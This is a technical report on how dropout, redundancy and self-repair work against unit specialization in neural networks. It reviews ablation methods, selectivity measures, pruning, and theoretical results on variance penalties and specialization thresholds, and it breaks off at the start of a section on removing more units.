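# Dropout, redundancy and self-repair as forces against unit specialization

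## Specialized, redundant and repaired units: the basic terms

An artificial neural network is a function made of many small parts. Each part takes numbers from the parts before it, weights and combines them, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is good, but the usual training objective doesn't constrain which part does what. The ability to recognise cats or continue a sentence in French may end up in a handful of parts or in thousands.

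Where a network carries out a function matters to researchers who want to explain the network by pointing to the part responsible, and to those who want to delete a skill by pruning (permanently removing units or weights) without changing anything else. Both tasks are easy if functions sit in dedicated parts. Several pressures in training work against that arrangement. The most direct is dropout, which switches parts off at random while the network trains.

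In this report, a unit is whatever part of a network a researcher removes or counts. It may be a single neuron, a channel in a convolutional network (one filter's map of responses across an image), or an attention head in a transformer. Transformers are the architecture of current language models, and their attention heads move information between positions in the text. A unit is specialized if it serves one or a few functions. A function is redundant if more than one unit, or set of units, can perform it.

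### Switching a unit off

To find out what a unit does, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output in a trained network and see what changes. Later layers still need a value from the unit, so every ablation has to supply one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the three standard choices. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, mean ablation with the unit's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with the unit's output on another input drawn at random.

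Suppose a unit outputs 1 on French text and 0 on everything else, and half of all inputs are French. Zero ablation makes every input look non-French to the later layers. Mean ablation outputs 0.5 everywhere, a value the unit never produces. Resample ablation signals French at random, including on half of the non-French inputs. All three remove information, which Li and Janson call deletion, and also insert some, which they call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that raises the network's loss (its measured error) the least. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences it must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that the standard methods count as a component's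 importance therefore came from the replacement value.

Which replacement value does the most damage depends on the architecture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that in convolutional networks for small images the mean did more damage than zero, probably because units in those networks often output zero anyway. In transformers, zero is usually thought to do more damage. All components read from and write to one shared channel, the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the intuition that a zero in that channel can push later components into states that never occurred in training, even when the ablated component was irrelevant to the task.

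The choice of replacement value can also reverse a conclusion. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the opposite test, which keeps only the components that seem to matter and replaces the rest. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The higher figure for zeros is misleading because zeroing also removed components that normally make the answer less likely.

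### Dropout

Dropout is close to ablation in what it does to a unit, but it happens during training, and the weights adapt to it. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced it as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidents of its training data. Call the probability that a unit stays in place $r$, the keep probability; the dropout rate is $1-r$. (Papers use the letter $p$ for either one, which causes some confusion.) For every training example, the algorithm draws a random mask $m_j$ for each unit $j$, equal to 1 with probability $r$ and to 0 otherwise, and multiplies the unit's output $y_j$ by it:

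$$\tilde{y}_j = m_j\,y_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde{y}_j + b_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the input to unit $i$ of the next layer, $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $b_i$ is a constant. The error signal then travels back only through the units that were not dropped, and the next example gets a new mask.

After training, all units are present at once, so without a correction the next layer would receive on average $1/r$ times as much as it did during training. Multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by $r$ corrects this. Hinton and colleagues used $r = 0.5$ and so halved the weights. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) note in *Dropout* that dividing the surviving outputs by $r$ during training and leaving the weights alone afterwards is equivalent. The mask then takes the value $1/r$ with probability $r$, so its mean is 1 and its variance is $(1-r)/r$. This variance, a fair measure of how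 strongly dropout disturbs the network, is 1 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and about 0.11 at a rate of 0.1.

A layer of $n$ units has $2^n$ possible masks, so dropout can also be seen as training a huge family of smaller networks that share their weights. The rescaled network approximates the family's average prediction well. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly masked networks per image to match its accuracy.

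Dropout is meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only when particular other units are present. Because any of its neighbours may be dropped, a unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of units. One easy way to meet this requirement is to duplicate what a unit does in other units. Srivastava and colleagues thought this a poor solution, for the same reason that plain repetition is a poor code for a noisy channel. Morcos and colleagues were less sure. They argued that a network with spare capacity could protect itself by copying, though training would reward only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. The next section proves that, in simple cases, dropout rewards spreading a function across units.

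### Selective, necessary, removable

Three claims about a unit are easy to confuse, and each needs its own measurement. A unit can be selective for a function, meaning it responds more to that function's inputs than to others. It can be necessary, meaning the function fails without it. It can also be removable, meaning its removal damages no other function.

For selectivity the common measure in image networks is the class-selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience:

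$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activity on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activity on all other classes. A channel that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The index runs from 0, for equal activity on all classes, to 1, for activity on one class only. Its authors concede that it can miss class information, since a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

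A unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much the network needs it. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index. The rank correlation was close to zero (0.095) on MNIST and negative (−0.428) in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a similar result in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, where removing class-selective channels did less harm than removing random ones. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identified the neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, that best separate machine-written from human text. For five of the six text generators tested, replacing those neurons' activations with their means lowered a detector's accuracy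 by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, hardly more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. The detector had access to all 9,216 neurons, and thousands of them held correlated information.

That last result points to a weakness in ablation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing units one at a time makes a property that several units share look unimportant. They instead added the average selectivity index to the training loss, with a coefficient that could raise or lower selectivity across the whole network at once. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and nearly to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy. This is better evidence than ablation that image classifiers can do without class-selective units, though the index measures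 only selectivity for classes, and a unit may still be selective for an edge or a texture.

Even if a task needs certain components, ablating others may harm it just as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons in a transformer) that mattered most for each of six tasks in five language models, then ablated them. For most tasks these components were necessary, in that ablating them hurt performance more than ablating random components of the same number and type. But ablating the components identified for a different task hurt performance about as much. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of scoring the components and 5.4 under another.

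### One function in three layouts

A toy example shows how redundancy and repair make the results of removing one unit at a time misleading. In this example, a network classifies a text as French when an internal score reaches 0.6. The intact network gives French text a score of 1, which it can build in different ways.

| Layout | Who supplies the score | Score after removing one unit | What it takes to lose the function |
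|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | One unit writes 1 | 0 | That unit |
| Shared | Four units write 0.25 each | 0.75 | Any two of the four |
| Main and backup | Main unit writes 1; backup writes 0, or 0.8 if the main unit is gone | 0.8 without the main unit, 1 without the backup | Both units |

Removing one unit at a time gives an accurate result only for the dedicated unit. In the shared layout, each of the four units seems dispensable, so a researcher using this test might conclude that none is involved in French. In the layout with a backup, the main unit supplies the whole score, yet removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The backup appears useless, and the selectivity index does not reveal its role because an inactive unit scores 0.

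In both redundant layouts, the network still works after losing one unit, but for different reasons. With four shared units, nothing compensates for the loss, and the other three output exactly what they did before. With a backup, a later part of the network changes its output in the same forward pass, without further training, which researchers call self-repair. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows this with constructed networks in which two or more carriers support a decision. Overwriting any single carrier with its value from an opposite input flips the decision, while deleting any single carrier from the weights does not. This pattern resembles self-repair, but the networks contain no repair mechanism. Telling the two apart requires recording the other units' outputs before and after the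 ablation.

The silent backup is an idealization. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating units already oppose the main unit in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They reduced the main unit's signal gradually instead of deleting it outright. A backup that switches on should stay unchanged at first and then respond abruptly, but most of the units they followed responded linearly. Of the 81 units that the main units could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. For example, if the main unit writes 1.2 and an opposing unit, or counterweight, writes −0.2, the counterweight's output rises as the main unit's signal is reduced. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task in four language models, with candidate units chosen for their link to words of truth and falsehood, so the share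 of counterweights may differ for other functions. A later section covers measurements of self-repair.

### When pruning can remove a skill

Clean removal of a skill by pruning needs two things. Few units must carry the skill, and those units must carry little else.

Redundancy breaks the first condition. In the shared layout a pruner must find and remove at least two units, and in a real network perhaps hundreds. Self-repair also breaks it, but this is harder to see because a count of the units involved, made in the intact network, is too low. A pruner who removes only the main unit is left with a score of 0.8 and a network that still recognises French. Self-repair involves no retraining, unlike relearning, which is the recovery of a skill through further training. If the backup also does other work in the intact network, removing it harms that work, so the second condition fails too.

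Superposition is the usual reason the second condition fails. A network in superposition stores more features than it has units, as overlapping directions in the space of the units' outputs. For example, two units can store three features at equal angles in the plane: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Removing the first unit erases the first feature and weakens the other two. If the second unit is removed instead, the first feature is unchanged but the other two become identical. Removing either unit therefore affects more than one feature. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

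Real models fall between the toy cases. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied words with two meanings, such as "match", in GPT-2. Ablating neurons that respond to one meaning made the model worse on sentences with that meaning but had little effect on sentences with the other. Ablating neurons that respond to both meanings hurt performance on both equally. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the neurons found for a domain mattered more to other tasks in that domain than neurons from outside it did. This held whether the neurons' values were replaced with zero, the mean or a value from a contrasting input.

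The size of the unit also matters. When Li and Subramani worked with whole heads and MLP blocks, the same components recurred across examples of a task, but they served every task, so these large units tended to fail the second condition. With single neurons, the damage was much more specific to the task. Yet the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of those that mattered for any one example, so single neurons tended to fail the first condition. Some of this inconsistency may come from the two scoring methods, which agreed poorly on which neurons mattered.

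### From half the units to none

If dropout favours redundancy, the history of its use should help explain which networks are hard to prune. Hinton and colleagues dropped half of the hidden units, and often a fifth of the inputs as well. Srivastava and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that a layer that needs $n$ units without dropout needs $n/r$ with it, where $r$ is the fraction of units kept. At the original rate, that is twice as many units. Training also took two to three times as long.

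Dropout rates in language models have fallen. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5 (another Google language model), and then to Meta's LLaMA, whose developers do not report using dropout, though this is weaker evidence than a stated rate of zero. The reason for the decline is fairly clear, since a large language model typically sees each piece of its training text about once and has little chance to overfit. Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two smaller models of the Pythia family, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The models without dropout did best on language modelling, grammar and question answering, and slightly better on a test of inference. Dropout is still used in fine-tuning, where a model goes over a small data set several times, and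 Liu and colleagues switched it back on for that stage.

Ahmad and colleagues measured compensating units in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models from the years after dropout had begun to disappear from pretraining, so its decline may not have made language models easier to analyze unit by unit. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training, also made image networks less dependent on single units and made the units less selective, although nobody designed it for that purpose. It remains to be explained why redundancy persists in models trained without dropout, and how much redundancy dropout adds where it is used.

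## What training with dropout rewards, in theory

To support their claim that dropout prevents co-adaptation, Hinton and colleagues showed the features that a small network's first layer had learned from MNIST. The features looked like pen strokes when the network was trained with dropout, but were hard to interpret otherwise. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They again found recognisable edges, strokes and spots only with dropout, although both versions reconstructed test images about equally well. Both comparisons relied on looking at pictures of weights, and neither measured whether the units depended on one another. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, still call the co-adaptation explanation hypothetical.

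Even if the claim is right, the units may still be copies of one another. An analogy from Srivastava and colleagues illustrates this. They wrote that ten conspiracies of five people each are a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy of fifty. Suppose each conspirator is a unit and the keep probability is 0.5. The group of fifty is complete about once in $10^{15}$ steps. A group of five is complete once in 32 steps, and at least one of the ten groups is complete in 27% of steps. The small groups do better because they are redundant, meaning any one of them can do the whole job, and fifty units that could each do it alone would do better still.

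### The variance penalty

For a network whose output is a plain sum, a few lines of algebra settle how much dropout favours spreading. Let $c_j$ be the contribution of hidden unit $j$ on a given input (its activity times its outgoing weight), and let $f = \sum_j c_j$ be the output with every unit present. With dropout, in the version that divides the surviving outputs by $r$, the output becomes

$$\tilde f = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{r}\,c_j$$

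Each factor $m_j/r$ has mean 1, so $\tilde f$ equals $f$ on average. The factors are independent and each has variance $(1-r)/r$, so the variances of the terms add up. If the correct output is $y$ and the loss is the squared error, the average loss over all masks is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\tilde f)^2\big] = (y-f)^2 + \frac{1-r}{r}\sum_j c_j^2$$

The first term is the error of the mean output. The second is a penalty on the variance that dropout causes, and it depends on how the computation is divided among the units. Hinton and colleagues had noted that the full network always has a lower squared error than its randomly thinned versions have on average, and the penalty equals that difference.

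Suppose the correct output is 1 and the units' contributions add up to 1. At $r = 0.5$ the factor in front of the sum is 1, so the expected squared error is $1^2 = 1$ if one unit produces the whole output and $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$ if four units contribute equally. Counting cases confirms both numbers. The single unit produces 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its squared error is always 1. Four units that each contribute 0.5 when present produce 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and the squared error averages 0.25.

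| Contributions | Penalty at $r = 0.5$ | Penalty at $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| One unit: 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Four equal units: 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Four unequal units: 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Main unit and counterweight: 1.2, −0.2 | 1.48 | 0.16 |

With $n$ equal units, the penalty is $(1-r)/(rn)$. At $r = 0.5$, going from one unit to two lowers it by 0.5, from two to four by 0.25, and from four to eight by 0.125. Each further copy helps less than the one before, but the formula sets no limit on the number worth having, contrary to what Morcos and colleagues expected. A later section adds a penalty for each unit, which does create a limit.

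The last row of the table shows the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models, which are units that oppose the main unit in the intact network. This arrangement has the largest penalty of the four, because the contributions cancel in the output while their squares add. So if counterweights are common in language models, this penalty is unlikely to be the reason. The formula doesn't apply to a backup that switches on in a later layer, since it treats each unit's contribution as fixed whatever happens to the others.

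A network can also reduce the penalty by producing a smaller output, and with only one unit the output becomes much smaller. At $r = 0.5$, the best single unit contributes 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.5, while four units contribute 0.8 in total and have a loss of 0.2. Srivastava and colleagues derived the equivalent result for linear regression with dropout on the inputs, where the penalty becomes a form of ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks weights toward zero. This form shrinks the weights more for inputs that vary more.

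### Equal shares in linear networks

The algebra so far compares layouts that someone has already chosen. It doesn't establish that training can find the cheap ones. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved that it can in the simplest network with a hidden layer, one without an activation function, whose output is therefore a linear function of its input. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If $v_i$ is the vector of weights into hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ the vector of weights out of it, the average loss under dropout is

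$$\text{error of the full network} + \frac{1-r}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i\|^2\,\|v_i\|^2$$

The product $\|u_i\|\,\|v_i\|$ measures how much unit $i$ matters to the output. In a linear network, many different weight settings compute the same function, because rotating the hidden layer (mixing its units in suitable proportions) doesn't change the output, though it does change the penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the squares of numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal. Mianjy and colleagues showed that every function such a network can compute has a version with equal products, which they call equalized, so a network with unequal products can't be optimal. For autoencoders that use the same weights in the encoder and decoder, they also proved that every local optimum is equalized, however small the dropout rate. When they trained linear networks with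 20 and 80 hidden units, the variance of the products fell steadily toward zero, and it fell faster with more dropout.

Equal importance is a weaker property than redundancy. Suppose an autoencoder with two hidden units has to pass on two independent features, the first multiplied by 4 and the second by 1. In the dedicated layout, one unit has weights $(2, 0)$ and the other $(0, 1)$, and the sum in the penalty is $2^4 + 1^4 = 17$. The weights $(\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$ and $(\sqrt2, -1/\sqrt2)$ compute the same function, but reduce the sum to 12.5. Dropout therefore favors this second layout, in which each unit carries both features instead of specializing in one. If both features had the same strength, the units in the dedicated layout would already be equally important, and mixing the features would not lower the penalty.

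The optimum also depends on the dropout rate. The theorems of Mianjy and colleagues imply that both features in the example remain, somewhat weakened, as long as $r$ is above 0.6. Below 0.6, the weaker feature disappears and both units carry the stronger one equally, which makes them copies. Mianjy and colleagues describe the general tendency as a bias toward low rank. The network computes fewer independent directions and spreads those it keeps over all its units.

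The proof relies on rotating a layer without changing what the network computes. This isn't possible when the layer has an activation function, so ordinary networks need a different argument.

### Neurons that line up

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derived the variance penalty for networks with nonlinear hidden layers, a single output and squared error, with dropout applied only to the last hidden layer. To check that the penalty accounts for dropout's effect in practice, they trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy was 79% with neither dropout nor any penalty, and over 88% with dropout alone or with only the penalty added to the loss. The learning rate was small, which matters because a second effect, which depends on the size of the training steps, appears at larger rates.

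Their main finding is that the neurons' incoming weights line up in a few directions, which they call condensation. They explain it with two neurons and two data points. Each neuron's contributions on the two points form a vector, $o_1$ for the first neuron and $o_2$ for the second. Many pairs of vectors add up to the target $o^*$, and the penalty is proportional to $\|o_1\|^2 + \|o_2\|^2$. If the target is $(1, 1)$ and each neuron handles one data point, the vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the sum of squares is 2. If both neurons contribute $(0.5, 0.5)$, it is 1. Any part of $o_1$ that points away from the target adds to the penalty twice, because $o_2$ has to cancel it with an equal and opposite part. The penalty is therefore smallest when the two neurons make the same contributions, which means that their incoming weights point the same way.

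Zhang and Xu prove a theorem about networks with one-dimensional inputs and ReLU neurons, which output zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line. If a network fits its data perfectly, and two of its neurons rise in the same direction but bend at different places between the same two neighbouring data points (away from the ends of the data), then some tiny change to the weights lowers the penalty and keeps the perfect fit. The same holds if the fitted curve switches between bending upward and bending downward more often than the data require. A network with either feature is therefore not at a minimum of the penalty.

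In Zhang and Xu's experiments with 1,000 hidden neurons, the starting weights were chosen so that ordinary training would hardly move them, but with dropout they gathered in a few directions. Noise alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause this condensation, since noisy training on batches of two examples didn't produce it. Adding dropout to a network that already fitted its data moved it to a condensed solution. When the data came from a network with a single hidden neuron, the 1,000 neurons ended up in two directions. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the effect isn't universal, since dropout produced no condensation with only one data point. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and counted the fewest directions needed to closely match every neuron's weights. The count was lower with dropout, although that network is well outside the scope of the theory.

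This is hard to reconcile with the view of Srivastava and colleagues that copying units is a poor solution, just as repetition is a poor code for a noisy channel. Codes that outperform repetition need a decoder, and a readout that only adds up contributions can't decode. When there is one output and a single neuron can compute the function, equal copies of that neuron are the best arrangement. When the function needs several directions, each direction gets a group of neurons. Dropout can therefore make individual neurons dispensable without making them less selective, since all the neurons in a group may be highly selective for the same feature.

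### A threshold for specialization

In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) asked whether units divide the work at all. They studied a teacher-student set-up, in which a student network learns from examples labelled by a teacher network. Because the teacher's hidden units are known, specialization can be defined exactly as a student unit matching one teacher unit better than the rest.

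Inputs $x$ are lists of $N$ independent Gaussian numbers. The teacher has $M$ hidden units with weight vectors $w^*_t$ and the student has $K$ with weight vectors $w_i$. With dropout masks $m_i$, the label and the student's output during training are

$$y = \sum_{t=1}^{M} g\!\left(\frac{w^*_t\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\right) + \sigma\zeta, \qquad \hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i\, g\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

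where $g$ is an S-shaped function, $\zeta$ is random label noise of variance 1 and $\sigma$ sets its strength. All outgoing weights stay fixed at 1, so the student learns only its incoming weights. Each training step uses one new example and lowers the squared error on it. At test time all units are present and the output is multiplied by $r$.

The student may have millions of weights, but its error depends only on a few overlaps:

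$$R_{it} = \frac{w_i\cdot w^*_t}{N}, \qquad Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{N}, \qquad T_{ts} = \frac{w^*_t\cdot w^*_s}{N}$$

$R_{it}$ measures how well student unit $i$ matches teacher unit $t$, $Q_{ik}$ how similar two student units are, and $T_{ts}$ how similar two teacher units are. In the main analysis the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, so $T_{ts}$ is 1 when $t = s$ and 0 otherwise. As $N$ grows, random fluctuations average out and the overlaps follow a set of differential equations exactly. A simulation with $N = 50{,}000$ matched the equations closely.

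Early in training the error drops and then stays on a plateau, where every student unit matches all teacher units equally. If the learning rate is small, the student units on the plateau are exact copies, each a multiple of the sum of the teacher's vectors. All the $R_{it}$ then have the same value $R_0$, given by

$$\frac{1}{R_0^2} = \big(1+(K-1)r\big)^2 - M + \sqrt{M^2 + (K-1)\,r\,\big(1+(K-1)r\big)^2\big(2+(K-1)r\big)}$$

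For two student units, two teacher units and no dropout, $R_0$ is 0.41, where a perfect match would be 1. The plateau is still a good solution, with an error (half the mean squared difference from the noiseless teacher) of 0.012, compared with 0.333 for a student that always outputs zero. Specialization can therefore reduce the error by at most another 0.012.

Earlier work had shown that without dropout the plateau is unstable. If a student unit happens to overlap slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, the difference grows until each student unit either aligns mainly with one teacher unit or becomes inactive. To find out how dropout changes this, Mori and Mignacco assumed equal numbers of student and teacher units and a small learning rate. They allowed each student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit to differ from its overlap with the others, shifted all the overlaps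 slightly from their plateau values, and calculated whether the shifts grow or fade. Below a critical keep probability the shifts fade, so the plateau is stable and the units never specialize. Integrating the full equations for a long training time gave nearly the same boundary.

They plot the critical value without stating numbers, but for two units on each side it takes only a short calculation from their equations. Let $q = 2R_0^2$ be the squared length of each student vector on the plateau, and tilt the first student unit slightly toward the first teacher unit and the second toward the second. The change in the average dropout loss has the same sign as

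$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{4+3q}}\;\frac{6+4q}{4+3q} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2q}} \;-\; r\sqrt{1+2q}$$

A positive value means training undoes the tilt. The expression is −0.14 at $r = 1$ and 0.36 at $r = 0.5$, and it crosses zero near $r = 0.86$, so a dropout rate of about 0.14 is enough to keep two units from specializing. The original rate of 0.5 is well above this threshold and the 0.1 used in BERT and GPT-2 is below it, but nothing suggests that the threshold for two units applies to networks that large.

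The three terms also explain why the threshold exists. The first two come from each student unit alone and favour the plateau. The last comes from the two units acting together and is the only one that favours specialization. Dropout multiplies it by $r$ because it contributes only when both units are present. The first unit can omit the second feature only when the second unit is present to represent it. In this model, specialization is therefore a kind of co-adaptation, and dropout prevents it for the same reason that it was meant to prevent co-adaptation in general.

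### Shared signal, separate noise

On the plateau dropout holds the units together, but it also makes them differ in what they pick up by accident. Mori and Mignacco studied this with two student units and a single teacher unit. Each student vector splits into a part along the teacher's vector, which is signal, and a remainder $\tilde w_i$ perpendicular to it, which is noise from random inputs and labels. They measured how far the two units share their noise by

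$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{Q_{12}-R_{11}R_{21}}{\sqrt{Q_{11}Q_{22}}}$$

Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and pick up much the same noise, which adds up in the output. With $r = 0.68$, the shared noise was clearly lower. The equations for the start of training explain why. The noise in each unit grows in proportion to $r$, because a unit must be present to learn, while the noise that both share grows in proportion to $r^2$, because both must be present. Each unit also matched the teacher less well, because it had received fewer updates. The error was still lower than without dropout, because noise that differs between units partly cancels in the sum.

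An unspecialized student has an advantage when labels are unreliable. With two student units and one teacher unit, a specialized student relies on one unit while the other is nearly inactive, whereas an unspecialized student uses both. At low label noise ($\sigma = 0.1$), little or no dropout was best throughout training. At heavy noise ($\sigma = 1$), a student with keep probability $r = 0.96$ specialized and ended with a higher error than an unspecialized student with $r = 0.7$. At $\sigma = 0.7$, the lower keep probability did better before specialization set in, and the higher one did better afterwards.

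The benefit of dropout in these results depends partly on the learning rate. When Mori and Mignacco also optimized the learning rate for the first phase of training, the best keep probability was 1, meaning no dropout was needed in that phase. On the plateau, a small amount of dropout helps even with a very small learning rate and no label noise. For a student far wider than its teacher, the best keep probability is $11/12$, or about 0.92.

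### Real data and wide networks

Several assumptions separate this model from an ordinary network. It has two layers, and its inputs are Gaussian noise without the structure of images or text. Every example is new, so the student can't memorise its training data, which is the problem dropout was invented to solve. Mori and Mignacco leave repeated data to future work. The second layer is fixed, so the student can't scale a unit's contribution by changing its outgoing weight. Mori and Mignacco expect more complicated patterns of specialization when that layer learns too. The phase diagram also assumes that the student has as many units as the teacher. Redundancy is most possible in a network with spare units, but the evidence for that case is mainly numerical and comes from a student with two units and a teacher with one.

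Chizat and colleagues found that the variance penalty can vanish in wide networks. They studied two-layer networks whose output is the average of $n$ units. As $n$ grows, the penalty survives only if the learning rate and the keep probability both shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and they consider training at such learning rates too slow to be practical. At ordinary settings, dropout instead amounts to computing the gradient with all units present and then updating a random selection of them. In a test with 4,000 hidden units on two classes of MNIST digits, masking only the updates gave almost the full benefit of dropout.

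That is a serious objection to explaining dropout's success by the penalty, but a less serious one to the claim that dropout works against dedicated units. Chizat and colleagues assume that each unit's output is bounded, so in an average over $n$ units none can contribute more than a fixed multiple of $1/n$, which rules out a unit that carries a whole function. The penalty disappears because the function is already spread across many units, in agreement with the $(1-r)/(rn)$ of the simple formula. If a wide network did put a function into a handful of units, each with a large share of the output, the full penalty would still apply to them.

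Specialization may also arise differently in wide networks. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) analyses very wide students that learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function before any of their neurons align with a teacher neuron. Mori and Mignacco's threshold doesn't cover that case, and their theory is even further from describing trained image networks, where researchers can remove units and measure the damage.

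## Networks trained with and without dropout, compared by removing units

The most direct test of the theory is to train one network with dropout and another without, remove units from both, and compare the damage. If the networks were otherwise trained identically, dropout must have caused any difference in damage. Experiments on a finished model can't establish this, because they don't show how the model would have turned out under different training. But this test requires training many networks, so researchers have mostly applied it to image classifiers and to networks with a few dozen neurons. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and the follow-ups from 2025 use very small networks. Language models are far larger, have a different architecture and train with little or no dropout, so the results may not hold for them.

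### Damage to single classes

Morcos and colleagues had judged a unit's importance by how much removing it hurt the network's overall performance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage to each class separately. They mainly studied AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by fully connected layers (the first two are fc6 and fc7). They trained it on Places, a set of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene classes, and removed one channel at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero.

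Removing one conv5 channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

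These numbers are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over classes, so a loss of 50 points on one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues used this to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. Both groups found that removing highly selective channels reduced overall accuracy less than removing other channels. But Zhou and colleagues also found that the more selective a channel was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class.

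Averaging over classes explains less when there are few of them. In CIFAR-10, which has ten, a loss of 50 points on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to notice. Yet Morcos and colleagues found no relation between selectivity and damage in the later layers of their CIFAR-10 networks. This may be partly because those networks used batch normalization, which both groups found makes channels less class-specific. The basic AlexNet did not use it.

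Each class has only 200 test images, so the worst of 365 losses could look large by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random mixtures of channels instead of single channels. Removing a mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class, so single channels carry class-specific information that random mixtures do not.

They also removed several channels in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five conv5 channels lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. A class therefore depended heavily on a small group of channels. But these results cover only the target class, and a group of channels used to recognise bedrooms probably helps with hotel rooms too.

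### Dropout on one layer

The conv5 channels in the basic AlexNet had specialized even though the next two layers, fc6 and fc7, used dropout. Zhou and colleagues then trained a version that also dropped half of the conv5 channels at each step. In that version, removing any one conv5 channel did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The new network was 2% less accurate.

Dropout also greatly reduced the number of interpretable conv5 channels. Zhou and colleagues counted a channel as interpretable if the image regions that activated it were a good match for the regions that people had labelled with one of 1,198 visual concepts.

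However, removing conv4 channels did more damage, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation. The variance penalty may explain this, since it applies only to the units that dropout switches off. A conv4 channel that feeds many conv5 channels can still carry a function alone, because its output still reaches later layers when a few conv5 channels are lost. Dropout on one layer may therefore move part of the specialization to the layer before it. Anyone looking for units to prune would then find none in the layer with dropout but might find some in the previous layer. The comparison seems to rest on one network of each kind, so the size of this shift is uncertain.

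Dropout does not always reduce accuracy. *Shannon observables* (2025) trained small classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each, and for some of them silenced one random neuron of a chosen layer in every forward pass. Their test accuracy was nearly the same as that of the ordinary networks, about 95.5%. This dropout was milder than that of Zhou and colleagues, since it removed a fifth of the layer instead of half.

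### Removing more and more units

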